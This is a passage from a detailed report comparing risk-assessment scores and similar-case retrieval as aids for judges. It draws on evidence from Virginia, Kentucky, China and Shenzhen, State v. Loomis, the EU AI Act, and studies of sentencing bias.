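The trial is more informative about accuracy than about consistency. Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge set cash bail needlessly or released someone who was later arrested again. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best rule was to show it only when the scores are fairly high and the violence flag is present, which would reduce the rate of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the final figures may differ.

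### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia has a longer record, with many judges. In the early 2000s its courts added risk scores to the state's sentencing guidelines for two groups. For nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offences, a high score raised the top of the recommended range. Ellis would be in neither group because of the knife.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. These people should be nearly identical apart from the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows the recommendation's effect.

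| Group | Effect of the recommendation at the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent felonies, low score | 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison; sentences about 23% shorter |
| Sex offences, high score | 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison; sentences about 34% longer |

Judges clearly paid attention to the scores. But the jump at the cutoff is also a new inconsistency, since two people whose scores differ by a single point are similar cases. If the one just above the cutoff got 13 months, the one just below would get about ten. People with the same recommendation were also treated differently, because judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent defendants recommended for diversion.

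To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. If imprisonment fell by five percentage points in both groups, the cause was probably something other than the scores. For nonviolent felonies, they found no net effect on the chance of imprisonment or on sentence length, because low scorers served less time and high scorers served more, and the two roughly cancelled out.

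If the scores had helped judges imprison the riskier people, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient to young defendants. Their age gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and their sentences became 12% longer by the same comparison. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

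This leniency lowered agreement with the score, but it did not necessarily lower consistency. If every judge takes a year off a sentence because the defendant is young, they all depart from the score but still agree with one another. However, some Harris County magistrates differed most in how they treated youth, which suggests that judges do not always agree about it. Counting only how often judges follow a tool does not show whether they agree with one another when they depart from it.

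Stevenson and Doleac considered two other explanations for why safety had not improved. One was that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend afterward, but in their data imprisonment reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the score predicted poorly. Even a new score they built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although both scores could sort many defendants into higher-risk and lower-risk groups.

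The sex-offence scores unintentionally reduced imprisonment and sentence lengths overall. The state had wanted longer sentences for high-risk offenders and gave judges no new reason to shorten anyone's. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores made leniency less politically risky for judges, who could point to the score if the offender committed another crime. Several judges had told them that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. This explanation is plausible but hard to test.

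Virginia's courts responded to the same risk scores to different degrees, which can widen the spread between judges. A low-scoring defendant gained more from the policy in a court that used the scores heavily than in one that ignored them. However, Virginia's results do not directly measure the spread between judges.

### How large the effects are overall

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give particular weight to the Dane County trial because it used random assignment. They also see little sign that judges rely too much on the tools. In one laboratory study they cite, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

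The review also covers an analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 observational studies of risk tools and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for imprisonment and 0.85 for reoffending. If half of a group would otherwise go to prison, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that share to about 39%, a large change. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues considered the evidence weak. A drop in imprisonment after a tool is adopted can also result from officials' own decision to jail fewer people.

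*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines Travis County, Texas, which includes most of Austin.

The average effect is at most modest, but differences between judges may still have changed. If a score makes lenient judges stricter and strict judges more lenient, the overall jail rate can stay the same while judges become much more consistent with one another. They could also become less consistent if some follow the score and others ignore it. Detecting either change requires comparing judges with one another before and after the tool is introduced.

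Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe their review as a synthesis rather than an exhaustive search. They left out research on legal information retrieval, so their conclusion covers risk scores but not lists of similar cases.

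## How free judges are to depart from the aid

A decision aid can make judges more consistent only if they give it some weight, and whether they do depends partly on what happens to those who ignore it. Courts that use these aids generally leave the final decision to the judge. But a judge who is formally free to depart from the aid may still have to write a report, persuade a superior, or take the blame alone if a released defendant commits a crime. Supporters of similar-case retrieval, such as Donohue, prefer it to risk scores partly because they expect it to leave judges more discretion. China is the obvious place to test that expectation because retrieval is most developed there.

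### China's duty to search

Opinions from the Supreme People's Court that took effect on 31 July 2020 set out when judges must search for similar cases. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), judges must search when a case is going to a meeting of the division's judges or to the court's adjudication committee, when the legal rules are unclear or conflict, when a court president or division head asks for a search, and in other relevant situations. An ordinary knife robbery like Ellis's would probably not need a search unless a court president or division head asked for one.

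The opinions rank past cases by the court they come from. The Supreme People's Court's guiding cases come first, followed by its model cases and its own judgments, then cases from the province's high court, and finally judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court. A judge who finds a similar case in one tier need not search the lower tiers. So a judge could stop at a loosely similar robbery case from the Supreme People's Court and never see a nearly identical one that a colleague decided last year.

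Judges should follow a guiding case if its facts and legal issues are similar, but they may choose whether to consider other cases. *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (China Justice Observer, 2020) reports that two of the top court's judges nonetheless see an "implicit binding force" in those other cases, strongest in judgments of the top court and the province's high court. If a party cites a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. If a party cites any other case, the judge can respond orally, and Supreme People's Court Monitor expected judges to prefer responding this way because it exposes them to less risk.

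Measures from 2021 widened the duty. CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards* (2021) describes them as covering the Supreme People's Court's own application of the law. The new triggers include difficult or sensitive cases and cases that might affect social stability. Yuan Ye, a law student who had interned in three Chinese courts, quotes the measures' rule on departures in full in *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*. Under that rule, a panel whose proposed result conflicts with a guiding case, or with a Supreme People's Court judgment in a similar case, should suggest sending the case to the division's judges' meeting. If confidentiality rules that out, the case goes up the hierarchy for a leader's approval, while a panel that follows the earlier case needs neither the meeting nor the approval.

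In Yuan's experience, participants in these meetings were very cautious about supporting such departures. Interns often did the searching, and the resulting reports usually copied the earlier court's reasoning without analysing whether it applied. Such reports show that someone searched, but they give a judge little help in explaining why the present case is different.

Procedures from May 2024 broadened the duty further by requiring courts at all levels to search a new official case database when hearing a case and to refer to similar cases in it (translated in part in Wininger, 2024, *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*). *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (Finder, 2024) adds that judges' use of the database counts in their performance evaluations.

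The database held 4,338 edited cases at the time, normally with no more than two on the same specific legal issue. Two cases can hardly show a range, so the database is a poor guide to how long a sentence should be. One of the judges Finder consulted complained that the summaries leave out too many facts, and that the original judgments are hard to find without names and case numbers. This makes it harder to depart from a past case, because a judge needs its facts to show how the present one differs.

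### Who receives the alert

A deviation alert is an automatic warning that a draft judgment differs from the outcomes of similar cases. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* describes early versions, which courts used mainly to monitor criminal sentences. The warning went to the judge's superiors, who could then start supervising the case. Recent reforms had restricted senior officials' review of draft judgments. The alerts partly restore that review, but only for judgments that stand out.

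Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which combines fieldwork with a study of court documents, found that judges now have to justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed. Luo quotes a provincial high court that described the change as one from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Some platforms also propose corrections. The courts' internal authorities often define which cases count as similar, so the people who supervise the judge may also control the benchmark. Luo concludes that deviation alerts create a presumption against independent reasoning. That seems a fair description of the rule, but Luo gives no figures for how often alerts go off or how often leaders reject a judge's explanation.

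Suppose an alert goes off when a sentence is more than 25% away from the median of similar cases. For Ellis's list, whose median is 48 months, any sentence from 36 to 60 months would pass and 84 would not. The calculation leaves out the fact that the robber who got 84 months had kept the clerk in a back room. If only the judge sees the alert, they can reconsider the sentence, keep it, and mention the back room in the reasons. If the court president sees it first, the judge has to decide whether the extra months are worth an argument with the person who evaluates their work.

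Who receives the alerts could make a large difference. Suppose alerts flag 100 draft sentences, 70 of which depart from the aid for a good reason and 30 by mistake. Private alerts might lead judges to correct 20 of the mistakes and keep all 70 justified departures. Alerts to superiors might lead judges to correct 28 mistakes but also abandon 35 justified departures. The second system removes 63 outliers instead of 20, so it looks far more successful to anyone who only counts outliers.

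### How Chinese judges treat cases in practice

Published judgments suggest that past cases carry less weight than these rules imply. More than 10,000 judgments on the Chinese courts' public website, nearly all from before 2022, mention guiding cases or similar-case searches, though many use the terms loosely. Parties cited an identifiable guiding case in 622 disputes from 2019 to 2021, counting linked judgments as one dispute. The courts gave no response in 524 of these, despite their duty to answer. They considered the guiding case but did not follow it in 74, and followed it in 24.

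Judges who declined to follow a guiding case often gave a one-sentence reason, such as that the facts were different, and appeal courts accepted this. None of the appeal judgments overturned a decision expressly because the lower court had failed to follow a guiding case, though a couple sent cases back because the lower court had ignored the citation altogether. Judges were more willing to use guiding cases they had found themselves, and did so without prompting in 173 disputes.

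These figures are more consistent with Luo's account than they seem. A court leader who asks about an alert has much more power over a judge than a party who cites a case. One judge wrote that a decision of the intermediate court directly above had "weak, latent binding force", and appeal courts have sometimes ordered a new trial because the lower court had not searched for similar cases. Chinese judges thus seem fairly free to ignore the cases that parties cite, but less free to ignore those that matter to their superiors. Readers also can't tell from the judgments how often a judge changed a draft after an alert, because search reports go into an internal part of the file.

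### Less time to disagree

A judge also needs time to depart from an aid. Shenzhen's courts built a system around large language models that now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. If a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year, that leaves about two hours and 40 minutes per case, down from about four hours in 2024. Courts in dozens more cities are to get the system.

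The software retrieves precedents and writes the reasoning for judgments, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that Shenzhen judges first make a decision, then have the model generate reasons, and then revise the text. This order is sensible because the judge commits to a result before seeing the model's argument. But the model can supply plausible reasons for whatever the judge first thought, and a judge who doesn't try to write the reasons loses one way of discovering that the decision is wrong.

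*Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Liu Guixiang, a Supreme People's Court judge, has stressed that humans must make the final decisions. But a busy judge with under three hours for a whole case may well accept a retrieved list or a drafted paragraph without examining it. We can't tell from the caseload figures how often this happens, but they do show that any rule requiring extra work from a judge who departs from the aid will be a heavier burden in Shenzhen than it was two years ago.

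### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The best evidence on risk scores comes from Kentucky, where judges had to do very little to depart from the aid. After an arrest, a pretrial officer phoned the judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and it did not change how officers calculated the score. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason of a few words, such as "flight risk".

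In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change and data on about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases.

Some of that rise could have another cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright therefore compared people on either side of the cutoff between moderate risk (13 points) and high risk (14 points). Being just on the moderate side raised the chance of lenient bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 percentage points afterwards, so the recommendation itself added at most 6.2 percentage points. Judges seem to have used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the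 law, and allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of at least 4.6 percentage points. Of the people just above the cutoff, 16% received lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in these marginal cases.

Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even among defendants who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors. Any judge would already have known that these defendants were low-risk, so it is hard to argue that judges simply learned something new.

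Albright attributes the effect to fear of blame, much as Stevenson and Doleac did for Virginia's sex-offence scores. A judge who followed the recommendation can shift blame to the legislature if the released person commits a crime. Fear of blame raises c in the earlier detention threshold of 1 / (1 + c), where c is the number of needless detentions that are as bad as one new offence. If a recommendation to release lowers a judge's c from 4 to 2, the threshold rises from 20% to about 33%, and the judge releases a person with a 25% risk without having changed their opinion of that person.

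The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or wanted to avoid even the small effort of giving a reason. Evidence from elections makes the blame explanation more plausible. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and following the recommendations more often made little difference to how many defendants missed court or were arrested again.

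A recommendation can push judges in whichever direction its designers choose. Kentucky's legislature could have matched existing practice by recommending leniency only for risk scores below 4, but it chose scores below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Even after lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points, judges still required money bail or detained the person in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended leniency. They were clearly free to depart from the recommendation, though it led them to require money bail or detain people less often than they otherwise would have.

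### Whether overrides improve decisions

An override is a decision that departs from the aid's recommendation. Protecting overrides is worthwhile only if some of them are good, and the most careful study of this is discouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges could override the algorithm for any reason. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

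Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York, to separate poor predictions from differences in tolerance for risk. Because the court assigned cases more or less at random, they could use the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released.

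For every 1,000 people released, about 24 more missed court or were arrested again under the judges' choices than would have under the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choices would have. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar-looking cases, so a court couldn't identify them by counting overrides.

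A survey suggests that considering mental health, drug use and money, which are outside the score, helped the more successful judges. They gave these factors more importance when deciding on bail, while the less successful judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The more successful judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

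The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably which ones override well, so a court could not reliably limit overrides to those judges. Overrides might be better in other settings, because these judges had little chance to learn anything that would justify a departure. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The study also does not cover sentencing, where desert matters too and later arrests cannot show whether a departure was right.

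### Whether retrieval leaves judges freer

The Chinese and American evidence does not support the general claim that retrieval leaves judges freer than scoring. The table shows how much the burden of departing from the aid varies among retrieval systems and among scoring systems.

| Aid | What a judge must do to depart | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| JSIN's sentencing statistics | Nothing beyond the usual reasons for a sentence | Lawyers who look up the figures |
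| Guiding case that a party cites in China | Explain in the judgment, though most courts don't | The parties and the appeal court |
| Supreme People's Court judgment, under the 2021 measures | Suggest sending the case to a meeting of judges | Colleagues and superiors |
| Chinese deviation alert | Justify the draft to court leaders | Superiors, before judgment |
| Kentucky's bail recommendation | Say a few words on the phone | The pretrial officer |

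Kentucky judges who used risk scores could depart from the aid more easily than Chinese judges who receive alerts, and Pennsylvania's judges could ignore their sentencing tool altogether. Much of this difference comes from the courts rather than the software. Chinese courts have a strict hierarchy and would probably supervise departures from a risk score just as closely. American federal judges are free to disregard JSIN, although it draws on past sentences as the Chinese system does.

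One advantage of retrieval is that it leaves judges more room to choose. Given a list of five sentences from 36 to 84 months, Ellis's judge can choose anywhere in that range without departing from the aid, and can use the facts of each case to explain the choice. A judge can follow a recommendation to release or detain in only one way, and a bare score provides few facts to argue with. Retrieval loses this advantage when a court turns the list into a permitted range.

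Retrieval supposedly protects judges' discretion, but it also makes departures easier for a supervisor to police than risk scoring does. Past sentences are in months, so a computer can compare them with the judge's draft and send a warning if they differ. A 55% risk of rearrest doesn't imply any particular sentence, so an alert based on a score would need a further policy that turned risk into months or into a decision about bail.

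### A rule that protects reasoned departure

Han (2024), who works at a court in Suzhou, makes a useful start in *The Procedure and Method for Judges to Respond to Similar Cases* by proposing that the parties submit a limited number of cases and argue about whether they are similar. The judge would then explain in the judgment whether the court had followed them. The discussion would take place in front of the people the decision affects, instead of in a meeting they can't attend.

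A rule should also require judges to give reasons whether they follow the aid or depart from it. If only departures need explaining, a tired judge will follow the aid. The explanation for a departure can be short, but it should name a fact that the aid missed or weighed wrongly. "The robber held the clerk for twenty minutes" would justify a longer sentence than the list of similar cases suggests, but "flight risk" would not justify overriding a score that already counts missed court dates, unless the judge had learned something more.

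Before judgment, alerts should go only to the judge. Court leaders could see totals afterwards, such as how often each judge departs from the aid and for what kinds of reason, but these should not count toward evaluations or promotion. An appeal court should not treat departing from the aid as an error in itself, or following it as a defence. This would remove some of the protection from blame that judges now get only by following the aid, though no court rule can stop voters from blaming an elected judge.

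For bail, courts should also track what happens after judges override the aid and tell them the results, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic city were apparently adding errors without knowing it. Courts could reasonably demand fuller reasons for detaining someone against a recommendation to release than for releasing someone against a recommendation to detain, because a mistaken detention can't be seen afterward.

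The requirement that the reasons be the judge's own is the hardest part to enforce, because a language model can draft an explanation for any result in seconds. A judge could use that draft to meet a duty to give reasons without anyone reconsidering the case. A court that uses such a model could require judges to write the sentence explaining a departure themselves before the model drafts the rest.

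## What a defendant can challenge

A judge's freedom to depart from an aid does little for Ellis unless somebody gives the judge a reason to depart, and that is mostly his lawyer's job. The lawyer has to know that the judge used an aid, see what it showed, have an argument that could change the result, and get a reasoned answer that an appeal court can check. The challenge can fail if any of these is missing, for example if the lawyer has a good argument against the 84-month case but never learns that the judge read it.

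If a defendant's lawyer has the list of retrieved cases, similar-case retrieval seems easier to challenge than a risk score, because lawyers routinely argue about past cases and few of them can argue about a regression.

### Knowing about the aid and seeing its output

A list of similar cases is probably easier than a risk score for a judge to use without the defence noticing. If Ellis's judge searches for similar robberies alone the night before sentencing, the judge may see no need to mention it, since judges have always read old judgments on their own. A risk score usually comes from somebody else, such as a pretrial officer or the author of a presentence report, so it is more likely to appear in a document that both sides receive.

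Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers in Shanghai often do not know that anyone has used the 206 system, which supplies both similar cases and predicted sentences. Those who do know cannot run a search or challenge the algorithm, which the companies behind it protect as a trade secret. When a prosecutor cites a prediction in plea talks, the lawyer cannot check whether the cases it is based on are similar to the defendant's. Public money pays for the system, so the state is equipping one side of a negotiation. Wu and Lin recommend giving the defence access too.

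The lawyer also needs to see more for a list of similar cases than for a score. A score requires the number, the inputs and the formula, while a list requires the full judgments, the description of Ellis's case that the software searched with, and some way to find out which other cases were in the pool.

### Arguing with a list of cases

Suppose Ellis's lawyer gets all of this a week before the hearing. The most familiar response is to distinguish a case, which means pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. Ellis's lawyer would ask the judge to set aside the 84-month case because of the back room. Without that case, the median falls from 48 months to 45. The prosecutor can reply that the robber who got 36 months returned the money, and removing only his case would raise the median to 54. If the judge accepts both arguments, the remaining sentences are 42, 48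 and 60 months, and the median is 48 again.

The lawyer can also offer a better match or dispute the facts the software matched on. The software matched Ellis on "one earlier robbery", which in his case meant taking a phone from a student. If most of the other robbers had earlier convictions for armed robbery, the match makes his record look worse than it is. An outright mistake, such as recording an injury when nobody was hurt, would undermine the whole list. The lawyer should then ask for a new search instead of distinguishing five irrelevant cases one at a time.

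A defendant will find it much harder to argue about cases that the ranking left out, because a list of five doesn't show what came sixth. These omissions could matter a great deal, since the top 30 results from word matching contained less than a quarter of the known relevant cases in the main Chinese test.

A lawyer who can search the same pool can at least check the judge's list. Suppose they find 40 robberies that share all the listed features with Ellis's, and 20 of those robbers got less than 36 months. All five cases on the judge's list got 36 months or more. If the software had picked five of the 40 at random, the chance of it picking none of the lighter sentences would be about 2%. That is a good reason to ask how the software ranked the cases, though it doesn't prove a fault, because the five may be the closest cases.

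American federal defence lawyers can already do something similar with sentencing statistics. *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases* (Yaeger, 2021) advises them to compare a client with everyone in the same box of the federal sentencing table. Yaeger is a former prosecutor who founded a company that does this kind of analysis. In his example, a box for theft and fraud, the guideline range was 33 to 41 months. More than 1,000 people fell into that box from 2015 to 2019. Their median sentence was 24 months, and over 66% of them got less than 33 months.

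Some of these people got credit for helping the government, and a prosecutor might object to counting them. When Yaeger removed them, the median rose only to 27 months, and over 58% still got sentences below the range. The most common sentence was 33 months. He suggests that judges who chose it may have thought they were being fairly lenient, although about two-thirds of similar defendants got less.

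Statistics like these also carry some legal weight. Yaeger cites Kimbrough v. United States, a 2007 Supreme Court decision under which a guideline has less authority if it departs from "empirical data and national experience".

Yaeger thinks the argument works best alongside individual cases, but these are hard to find. Federal judges rarely write opinions when they sentence someone, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission removes names, case numbers and exact dates from its public data. He describes matching these records to cases, which takes skill and money.

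JSIN, which came out later the same year, lets any lawyer make the simpler statistical argument for free. The Commission also publishes its rules for counting unusual sentences, such as treating life imprisonment as 470 months, so a lawyer can explain why an average might mislead. But JSIN doesn't provide individual cases that a lawyer could distinguish from the defendant's. A defendant who can pay for an analyst therefore still has better arguments than one who can't, though both are in a much better position than a defendant in Shanghai.

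### Arguing with a score

A lawyer's best challenge to a risk score is to find a wrong input, such as the wrong date for Ellis's missed hearing on his PSA report. This is in one respect stronger than distinguishing a case, because a judge may reasonably think a distinction such as the back room unimportant, but can't reasonably keep using a score that rests on the wrong date.

If the formula is secret, the lawyer can correct a wrong date but cannot tell whether the correction changes the score until somebody runs the software again. The lawyer also doesn't know which inputs affect the score most, and so which ones are worth checking.

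A lawyer can also argue that the tool predicts badly for people like Ellis, or that nobody has tested it in his state. This usually takes a statistician and records of what happened to many other defendants. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the judge should give the score less weight, but not that Ellis is low-risk.

A weight is even harder to challenge. The PSA adds two points to the new-arrest score of anyone aged 22 or younger, because people of that age had more new arrests. No fact about Ellis can refute that pattern, so his lawyer can only argue that he differs from the group in ways the score leaves out, perhaps because he has moved in with a relative who will bring him to court.

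A defendant can legitimately argue that a COMPAS score doesn't fit their case. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't account for. The department also acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offence.

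A judge can tell Ellis that the 48-month case is the closest because that robber also had an earlier conviction, and an appeal court can read the case and disagree. If Ellis objects to a risk score instead, the judge may have little to say except that the score is one factor among several. Wisconsin's highest court accepted an answer much like that.

### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on a defendant's right to challenge a risk score. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the shooting charges but let the judge consider them at sentencing.

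The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high on all three risk scales. The report also warned that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

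Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, which includes the right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, treated the COMPAS formula as a trade secret and would not say how it weighted the factors. Loomis compared his case to Gardner v. Florida, in which a judge had based a death sentence partly on information the defence never saw. Four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court said in 1977 that this denied the defendant due process. An expert witness for Loomis added that the judge could not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

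The court replied that Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts made the scores inaccurate. He could check that he had 12 arrests, but not how much they counted toward his scores or whether they should count that much. The court did not ask whether COMPAS would meet the test for expert evidence at a trial, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

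Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. The two sides could not settle the point because the formula was secret. The court nevertheless concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. The court did not decide whether using gender violated equal protection, an issue closer to Starr's argument against such scores, because Loomis had not raised it.

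No justice dissented. Wisconsin judges may consider COMPAS, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely serve a sentence in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and give five warnings:

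- The company has refused to disclose how COMPAS weights factors or calculates scores.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has finished checking it on people in Wisconsin.
- Its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

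Loomis lost, although his judge had not known about these warnings. The judge had said after sentencing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted that.

Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the person they were sentencing. She also thought that her colleagues did not understand COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, so she thought the court needed the brief from Northpointe that it had refused to accept.

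The warnings' more basic weakness is that they don't tell a judge how much to discount a score. A judge who reads that some studies raise questions still can't tell whether Ellis's 8 should be a 6. Warnings in general do little to reduce anchoring, and these give the defence no new information about the formula. They are still of some use to Ellis's lawyer, who can point out that the state's highest court has endorsed five reasons for caution.

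The rule about independent factors may help defendants even less. Most people with a high score also have a long record, so a judge can nearly always name another reason for the sentence. An appeal court then cannot tell whether the score lengthened it. The judge's assurance that it did not doesn't settle the question, since judges' stated reasons can omit things that influenced them.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because considering the score is pointless unless it sometimes changes a sentence, and any sentence it changes depends on it at least in part.

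### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more of the burden on makers and users by imposing duties on them for AI systems it classes as "high-risk." These include systems meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies software as high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case, picks out relevant precedents and suggests how they apply. A system that matched Ellis's robbery with five others and recommended a sentence would almost certainly qualify. Software that searches by keyword or by broad area of law is only a search engine and is not high-risk. A public case-law database is also exempt, even if users can search it in ordinary language. A judge could therefore paste a summary of Ellis's robbery into such a database and get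 a list much like the one from a high-risk system, but none of the duties attached to high-risk systems would apply.

These examples could still change. The European Commission published its guidelines on high-risk AI as a draft in May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the guidelines are not binding and have no formal timetable for adoption.

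The Commission's examples for courts do not mention risk scores. Elsewhere, the Act bans AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It treats some other tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use them. A machine-learned score that a judge weighs with other evidence would probably count as high-risk too. It is less clear whether a score that adds up nine factors counts as AI, and the same doubt applies to Brazil's ban.

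The most useful provision for defendants is Article 86 of the AI Act. It covers people who face a decision based on the output of a high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, also requires users of these systems to tell the people affected. Together, these articles would help Ellis find out that the judge used a list and how it affected the decision.

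They would not give the defendant the ranking formula or the cases it left out. A court could also reply that the list merely confirmed its view and was not the basis for its decision, much as the judge in Loomis's case said of COMPAS. National or EU law can restrict the right as well.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties but did not change Article 86:

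| Date | What applies to AI that assists judges |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The right to an explanation |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules that class these systems as high-risk, and the main duties on their makers and users |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for systems that public authorities already use |

The right to an explanation depends on the system being high-risk. The rules that make it high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that a defendant can use the right before then. A court that starts using a tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could have until August 2030 to comply.

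### Whether retrieval is easier to challenge

Retrieval is easier to challenge if the defence gets the list of retrieved cases and their full judgments, and can search the same pool. The defence lawyer can then contest the comparison using ordinary legal skills, and an appeal court can check it by reading the cases. These conditions are hard to meet, and Shanghai's system meets none of them.

If the lawyer has the list but cannot search the pool, the PSA is arguably easier to challenge. Its score depends only on nine factors and their points, all of which the defendant can see, whereas a list always depends on cases that nobody in the courtroom has seen. Ellis may not be able to change the weight on his age, but he can find out exactly what it is. COMPAS does not have this advantage, nor does a predicted sentence shown without the cases behind it.

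What a defendant can challenge also depends heavily on how much time the lawyer has. Before sentencing, the lawyer may have weeks to read five judgments and look for another. A bail hearing can last less than five minutes, which is long enough to correct a wrong date on a PSA report but not to read even one judgment.

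## Whether each design carries past bias forward

Both designs can carry bias from old records into new decisions. In retrieval the bias comes from earlier judges' decisions, while in a risk score it usually comes from police records, because the outcome being predicted is an arrest. A bias that adds a few months to the sentences of a whole group doesn't show up in any one defendant's file, so a lawyer can't point to it there as they could to a wrong date or a badly matched case.

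### How much bias past sentences contain

*What is the external validity of sentencing research?*, by Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith, gives the best estimate of the disparities that a pool of past cases would carry forward. It combines 66 studies of race and 74 of gender, all of which compared prison terms after allowing for legal factors such as criminal record. Ethnic minorities received terms 2 to 3% longer, and women received terms 13% shorter than men's. The racial gap was similar everywhere, while the gender gap varied widely and was close to zero in some places. On a 48-month sentence, the gaps are about one month for race and six months for gender.

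The racial figure probably understates the problem. It covers the length of prison terms but not the decision to send someone to prison, and it treats all minorities as one group. The studies also use the defendant's record without correcting for bias in how it was built up. If police stop one group more often, its members will have longer records for the same conduct, and the extra punishment will appear justified in the results. The same problem arises when a retrieval system uses Ellis's earlier robbery to match him with past cases.

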